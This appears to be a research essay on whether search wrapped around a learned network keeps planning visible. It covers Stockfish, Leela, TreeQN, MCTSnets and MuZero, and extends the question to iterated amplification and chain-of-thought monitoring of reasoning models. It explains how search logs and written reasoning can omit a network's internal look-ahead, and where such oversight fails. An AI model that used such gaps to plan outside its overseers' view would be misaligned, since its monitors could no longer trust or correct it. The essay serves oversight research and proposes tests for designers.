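Hubinger and colleagues predicted that penalizing computing time would make learned search less likely, because training would work out useful heuristics in advance instead of leaving the work until the network runs. NNUE is a good example of the kind of network they expected. But its training loss doesn't penalize time, and gradient descent doesn't account for how often the search will call the network. The developers impose the penalty before training, by choosing a network small enough to run at the speed they want.

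Stockfish's developers decide whether to adopt a change by having the new and old versions play thousands of games under a time limit. These games test the network and the search together, so a network gains nothing by slowly working out what the search would have found quickly. The results influence the network's size, inputs and training data. AlphaGo Zero's contest between networks also tested them together with search, but every network in it had the same design.

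Stockfish 18 added "Threat Inputs", for which hand-written code identifies the pieces under attack, meaning those that could be captured on the next move, and passes this information to the network. A larger network could work this out from the positions of the pieces, as Leela's piece-movement heads seem to.

The developers don't always choose the option that needs the least computation. Stockfish 16.1 added a second, smaller network for positions that were easy to judge. Stockfish 19 removed it because the program played better without it in positions where the small network had done poorly.

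No one appears to have published a test for look-ahead in an NNUE network, although researchers have measured how its evaluations depend on concepts such as material and king safety. The claim that it contains little or no look-ahead is therefore an inference from its few layers and its training data. An easy first test would be to give the network the knight puzzle and others like it without any search, then add a black piece that guards the mating square. If the evaluation dropped sharply only when the added piece prevented the mate, researchers would have a reason to examine the network's internals for look-ahead.

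Limiting computing time also has a drawback for safety. Hubinger and colleagues note that if a mesa-optimizer appeared anyway, the limit could favour one that pursues a simple substitute for the intended objective, because working out what serves the intended objective takes longer.

### Training through the search

In Stockfish, gradient descent never trains the network to rely on the search. It could do so only if the loss scored the search's result and the gradients passed back through the search. Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018) observe in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* that evaluation functions are usually trained without regard to how a search will combine their outputs. They list some older exceptions, including Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which tuned its evaluation function so that a minimax search using it would give accurate results.

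Later systems built the planning procedure into the network. Value iteration networks, which Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2016, suit tasks such as finding a route across a map. Each step updates the value of every square using the values of the squares an agent could reach next, so the value of a goal spreads outwards. This requires planning over every possible state at once, which is impossible in chess.

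TreeQN builds a small tree instead. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, designed it to replace the network in a DQN. In a game with four actions and a tree two moves deep, it chooses an action as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current observation into a list of numbers, z.
2. A learned transition function predicts the next list for each of the four actions, and then does the same from each result. This gives 20 predicted states.
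3. Learned functions predict the reward, r, for each action and the value, V, of each predicted state.
4. The program works back from the ends of the tree to the current position, combining these predictions into a value for each action.
5. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

The rule for the fourth step is

Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ · [ (1 − λ) · V(z′) + λ · b ],

where z′ is the state that action a leads to, γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less, and λ sets how much weight the deeper part of the tree receives. At the ends of the tree, V(z′) replaces the whole bracket. The remaining term, b, is an average of the values of the actions available from z′, weighted towards the best ones.

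Farquhar and colleagues chose a weighted average of the action values, instead of the highest value as in a standard search, so that training could adjust every branch. If two actions have values of 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the weighted average, b, is 1.73. About 93 per cent of the gradient then goes to the better action and 7 per cent to the other, which would get none if only the highest value were used.

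The training loss compares the final values with the rewards the agent later receives, and gradients flow back through the tree into the encoder. Suppose pushing a box to the right will trap it two moves later. If the tree already gives that push a low value, the loss is small, and training does little to make the encoder detect the trap by itself. The 2019 prediction depends on this happening.

Farquhar and colleagues did not test whether the encoder learned less look-ahead as a result, but their findings give reason to doubt that built-in search keeps planning readable. The branches with the highest values sometimes looked sensible, but the agent often didn't go on to take those actions. They left out an extra loss that pushed the predicted states to match the states the agent really reached, because it gave no benefit. The network could learn to use the tree for any computation that improved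 the final values, whether or not it resembled search.

In a box-pushing game, TreeQN learned faster and did better with a tree two or three moves deep than with a tree one move deep. In Atari games, extra depth made less difference, and much of the benefit came from the first level of the tree. TreeQN also beat ordinary DQNs with wider or deeper networks in most of the games, so the tree's structure helped even if the agent wasn't using it to plan far ahead.

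### MCTSnets and a search with no information

MCTSnets use the real rules of Sokoban, so every state in the search tree is a real position. For each position, the network stores a list of 128 numbers instead of a visit count and an average value. One learned part creates the list when the search reaches a new position, another chooses which branch to follow, and a third updates the lists on the way back to the root. A final part turns the root's list into a probability for each action.

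Guez and colleagues trained the network to predict the moves of a conventional tree search that ran about 2,000 simulations per move, so its labels came from search, as AlphaZero's do. But the loss scored the prediction the network made after running its own search of 25 simulations, so anything useful this search found improved the network's score.

The trained system solved 84 per cent of levels. A conventional search with learned policy and value networks solved about 65 per cent with the same number of simulations.

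Guez and colleagues also trained a version with a sham model of the game, in which every simulated action left the position unchanged and gave no reward. It had as many weights as the normal version and could do the same amount of computation, but its search provided no information about future positions. It solved fewer levels, so the normal version was using the positions its search visited.

These two versions come close to the missing experiment. They have the same design and labels, but only one gets useful information from its search. The sham version must do any looking ahead within its weights. If getting credit for the search's work keeps a network from learning to look ahead, a probe for future moves should find more look-ahead in the sham version than in the normal one, at least on levels that both can solve. Guez and colleagues compared only how many levels the two versions solved.

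Even in MCTSnets, outside search would probably not fully replace look-ahead inside the network. With only 25 simulations, the network has to choose which branches to explore, and some look-ahead would help it choose well. Training rewards each simulation for reducing the loss. For example, if a simulation raises the probability of the correct action from 40 to 50 per cent, the loss falls by 0.22, and the choices that led to that improvement become more likely.

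### Which way search pushes

Whether outside search replaces look-ahead inside the network depends mainly on whether training scores the network alone or together with the search. In either case, the network's size and depth limit how much look-ahead it can learn. In the table, M marks a measured result and I marks an inference. Unmarked entries describe the system's design or the state of the research.

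| | AlphaZero | MuZero | Leela | Stockfish | TreeQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network learn to predict search results? | Yes, visit counts | Yes, visit counts | Yes, visit counts | Yes, values, mainly in quiet positions | No, it learns from rewards |
| Do gradients pass through the search? | No | Only along the moves played | No | No | Yes, through the whole tree |
| Size and depth of the network | Large and deep | Large and deep | 109 million weights, 15 layers | Few layers, most weights in the first | Small encoder, tree one to three moves deep |
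| Cost of each evaluation | High: 80,000 positions a second (M) | High (I) | High (I) | Very low: over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware (M) | Grows quickly with the depth of the tree |
| Likely effect on look-ahead inside the network | Encourages it (I) | Encourages it (I) | Encourages it (I) | Discourages it (I) | Discourages it in the encoder (I) |
| Evidence from inside the network | No direct test | No direct test | Look-ahead in some positions, found by Jenner and colleagues (M) | No direct test | Encoder untested; agent often leaves the best-rated branch (M) |

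## What this means for designs that rely on external search

A designer who wants to avoid mesa-optimizers might copy AlphaZero on purpose and put a hand-written search around a learned network. The safety argument for doing so runs roughly as follows:

- The system plans in code that people can read, so a record of the search is a record of its plans.
- The learned network only proposes actions and evaluates situations.
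- Training therefore has no reason to produce a learned planner with an objective of its own.

A designer who relied on external search for safety would need something close to the full argument to be true, which is more than Hubinger and colleagues claimed.

### How much of the planning appears in the search tree

Leela's policy network looks ahead in some positions, which contradicts the claim that the network only proposes and evaluates. This also weakens the claim about readable plans. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, Leela's search log begins with the current position and a prior for each legal move, with most of the probability already on the knight move. The rook's later move to h4 enters the log only when a simulation reaches it, although the network may have used that move to set the prior. If the search stopped after one position, the log would contain the chosen move but none of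 the look-ahead that led to it.

The policy also determines which branches the search examines. Under the PUCT formula, a move that the search has never tried has an exploration bonus of c_puct · P · √N, where P is its prior and N is the number of simulations so far. Suppose the search initially assumes that the move's value is d below the leading move's total score. It will first try the move after about

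N = (d / (c_puct · P))²

simulations. With c_puct = 1.25 and d = 0.3, a move with a prior of 1 per cent has to wait for 576 simulations, and one with a prior of 0.1 per cent for 57,600. A low enough prior therefore keeps an option out of the tree altogether, and the log gives no reason for it.

A designer can make the search try every legal move at least once from the current position, as Leela's self-play settings do. If the search also does this deeper in the tree, the computation needed grows quickly. With 30 legal moves a turn, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves.

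### Searching where MuZero's model has little experience

AlphaZero's designers could run a wide search that ignores the policy, because the search applies the actual rules of chess in every branch. MuZero's search depends on a learned model, which may be wrong about actions that the agent rarely takes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well the model predicts the results of such actions.

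One study trained MuZero agents on the Atari game Breakout and on two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. For many sequences of actions, it compared the total reward the model predicted with the actual total. The predictions were accurate for short sequences but got worse as the sequences grew longer, even for actions the agent would choose. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models saved early in training also made inaccurate predictions about the better policies that the same agents learned later.

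He and colleagues tested how this affects search. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so the results would depend on the model alone. Search guided by the policy improved on the raw policy in the two control tasks, though by much less than search using the real environment. In Breakout it never beat the raw policy. When they replaced the policy with equal priors for every action, search still worked somewhat in the pole-balancing task but failed completely in the other two tasks.

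Jinke He and colleagues conclude that the policy keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well. This helps MuZero play but makes the search a poor independent check on the policy. If an overseer suspects that the policy wrongly rules out an option, searching without the policy won't reliably show whether that's true, because the model is least reliable for actions the policy avoids. Hamrick and colleagues found that MuZero's performance collapsed when its search ignored the policy, even when the search used the real rules instead of the learned model, so errors in the value head can cause the same problem.

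These are small tasks, and the complete agents, with their value networks, did play much better with search than without it throughout training. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examines how MuZero can play so well with an inaccurate model. For 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, the researchers trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board or screen.

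In the board games, the decoded pictures were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry after 20. In the Atari games, small moving objects soon blurred or disappeared. The Gomoku search trees also contained impossible positions. One branch put a stone on an occupied point, and another continued after Black had won and showed White completing five in a row. The model's value estimate still favoured Black, so the extra moves did no harm, but the tree would have misled anyone who read it as a plan. The decoder makes such trees easier to read, but its pictures were worst in unfamiliar states, which an overseer would most want to inspect.

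Part of the explanation for MuZero's strength is that the search averages many estimates. If μ is the true value of a move and δ₁ to δₙ are the errors in n estimates, the average is

μ + (δ₁ + … + δₙ) / n.

In Go, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, so averages over 15 or 30 steps were more accurate than single predictions. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors accumulated.

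Averaging cancels errors only when some estimates are too high and others too low. If a move is worth 0.2 and every estimate is 0.3 too high, the average stays at 0.5 however long the search runs. A network that had learned to value the wrong thing would make consistent errors like these.

### What external search still offers

None of this shows that Leela has an objective of its own. Its policy learned from searches for winning moves, so one would expect it to look ahead in order to win. Even its preference for safe moves, which leads it to reject some winning sacrifices, looks like a rule of thumb applied too broadly. The safety argument's conclusion may therefore be true of Leela, but the argument doesn't establish it, because it relies on a false claim about what the network does.

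External search also corrects many of the network's mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues found that it recovers nearly all of the forgotten puzzles. In most of the few that the self-play search missed, the value head had wrongly evaluated the position after the winning move. Search can correct a bad move proposal much more easily than a bad evaluation.

Hard-coded search lets designers train the evaluation directly on the stated goal. An example from Hubinger and colleagues shows why this might help. In training, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the system earns a reward when the lamp is on. Training based only on the system's actions could produce a system that values button presses or one that values light, since both would press the button. A network trained to predict the reward would have to get the timing right. Predicting the reward at the moment of the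 press would increase its loss, even though that mistake leads to the right action.

Hubinger and colleagues add that training still does not fully determine how such a network scores inputs unlike its training data. If the lamp had always been the only source of light, the network might have learned to predict reward from the brightness of the room. It would then give a high score to opening the curtains. A stronger search would be more likely to find such an option, because it looks for whatever the network scores highest. In chess, game results keep correcting the evaluation during training, but many real-world goals have no result that is as easy to check.

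### Training a model to reproduce a slower process

AlphaZero's method has also influenced proposals for training safe AI systems. In October 2017, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that the Go program demonstrated how one such proposal could work. In AlphaGo Zero, the search improves on the policy's choice of moves, and the policy then learns to match the search.

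Christiano proposed replacing tree search with other ways of getting better answers from a model, such as letting it call copies of itself to answer parts of a question. The model would then learn to give the combined answer directly, and the process would repeat. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call this iterated amplification and describe it as closely related to expert iteration. They intend it for tasks too complicated for a person to demonstrate or judge.

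Suppose a model has to decide whether a tenant can leave a lease early. Before distillation, copies of the model work out which clauses apply, how much notice they require and whether any law overrides them, and a person can read each question and answer. After distillation, the model gives its verdict at once. It might still carry out similar steps internally, or it might have learned shortcuts, and a correct verdict doesn't show which. Leela's network also learned to predict the output of a readable process, and it ended up with look-ahead that took researchers years to find.

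Iterated amplification allows the model to plan, so this doesn't refute it. It requires the slow process and the distillation to preserve the model's alignment, roughly its tendency to do what people want. Christiano wrote that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, but that letting an aligned model "think longer" might. A commenter replied that ordinary supervised learning isn't a safe way to distil the result, and thought making this step safe was the hardest part of the proposal.

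We can't learn from AlphaGo Zero whether the steps preserve alignment. AlexMennen (2018) pointed out in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people usually measure a Go program's success on a single scale, without separating alignment from capability. Another commenter on Christiano's post observed that a game of Go eventually has a winner, which keeps the policy from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded in this sense than iterated amplification generally is.

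### Reasoning models and tree search

Sandmann and colleagues compare Leela's training with that of reasoning models, which are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. For each problem, the model writes several chains, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful chains more likely and the failed ones less likely. In this comparison, the possible continuations of the text form the tree, and each chain is one path through it. As in Leela, training teaches the model to produce what the search found.

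Sandmann and colleagues also explain where the comparison breaks down. Leela's search passes values back up the tree, so one good discovery can direct later simulations to a move that the policy rated poorly. Separate chains don't share information in this way. If the model has a probability p of writing a successful chain, the chance that at least one of k chains succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each chain has probability p = 0.001 of writing the solution, at least one of 16 chains succeeds about 1.6 per cent of the time. The rest of the time every chain fails, and training has no successful one to reinforce. Training would therefore rarely correct a habit like Leela's preference for safe moves if the habit kept the model from writing the solution.

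AlphaZero's policy learns to do without the search, whereas a reasoning model learns to write better chains of thought, so its steps stay visible unless developers also train it to give the answers alone. In that respect, reasoning models look safer than AlphaZero. But AlphaZero's log is an exact record of the positions its code examined, while a chain of thought is itself output from the network. Checking only the final answer doesn't ensure that the chain matches the computation that produced the answer.

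### How much planning goes unwritten

Language models can plan a short way ahead without writing the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models from the Qwen-3 family sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", the model has to anticipate a word like "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually succeeded and had internal features for the later word. Switching those features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped when a model had failed. In rhyming couplets, though, even the larger models seldom chose the earlier words of a line to suit a rhyme they had already picked.

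Longer plans seem to be much harder. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested models on a puzzle in which several equally long paths leave a central point. The model is given the links and the end of one path, and must name the first step towards it. All the paths look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the links internally. The researchers trained each model on puzzles of one length and rewarded only the final answer. A tiny transformer learned to trace three steps, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven. These figures are generous because any result reliably better than chance counted as success. A model taught to write out its steps solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

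The paper presents this as support for monitoring chains of thought, because models may have to write down any long plan. But the limit is on what models discover in training, not on what they can carry out. When earlier researchers trained small transformers on a mix of short and long puzzles, the models traced at least 15 steps in one pass. Self-play in chess also provides short and long combinations, each with a search result to learn from. Training on search results might therefore teach deeper internal planning than rewarding final answers does.

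A broader measure also suggests that unwritten reasoning is limited but growing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a June 2026 study, found that GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, with 50 per cent reliability and no written reasoning. The equivalent time for frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. Redwood Research, which published a summary of the newer study, says the two rates differ because most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning. Some of the questions tested factual recall, so three minutes is only a rough measure of reasoning.

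Models that write out their reasoning don't appear to have the whole solution in advance. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that a model's internal states early in a chain of reasoning can contain a rough indication of the answer, but not a precise plan for reaching it. On tasks with several dependent steps, a clear signal for the final answer appeared only near the end of the chain.

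A chain of thought probably shows most of a long plan but can leave out a short one. Short plans may still matter, because Leela's look-ahead seems to reach at most about seven moves and is enough to determine whether the network sacrifices a piece.

### Checks for designers

The easiest check is to save copies of the network during training and test them with the search switched off. The tests should include problems that need several steps of look-ahead, because overall playing strength is a poor measure of that ability. A rising score shows that the network depends less on the search, which gives the designer a reason to examine its internal workings, but it doesn't prove that the network has learned to plan. The equivalent test for a reasoning model is to measure its accuracy when it has to answer immediately.

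The designer could then train probes to predict the system's later steps from its internal activations. Probes alone can be misleading. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict its future outputs, even though counting requires no plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found information about upcoming rhymes in all three model families they tested, at more than ten model sizes. They then altered that information at the end of the preceding line and found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, depended on it.

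Nainani, Watts and colleagues therefore combine probing with intervention in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). They look for an internal feature that points towards a later word, then suppress it. They count the behaviour as planning only if the next word changes, at least one word in between changes, and the later word disappears. In one programming task, a small model wrote a comma because it was going to sort a list by its second column. When the feature for the column number was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed. But the same model completed a rhyme without planning it, although Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned when given the same prompt. Results from one model may not apply to another, so a designer would have to test their own system on the tasks that matter.

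Designers can learn the most by building the system both with and without distillation. The designer of a game-playing program could keep the search and the value network the same, and replace the policy with one that never learned from search results, such as a simple hand-written rule for ordering moves. If the program is nearly as strong with the same computing time, the designer can leave distillation out and keep more of the planning in the tree. This is more likely to work when the search uses the real rules, since MuZero's search did badly without its learned policy.

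For a reasoning model, the designer could compare copies from before and after training on successful chains of thought, testing how well each copy answers without writing out its reasoning and how faithfully its written reasoning reflects the computation behind its answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends the before-and-after comparison of faithfulness, but reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of such tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results using different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report such results systematically in its safety framework reports.
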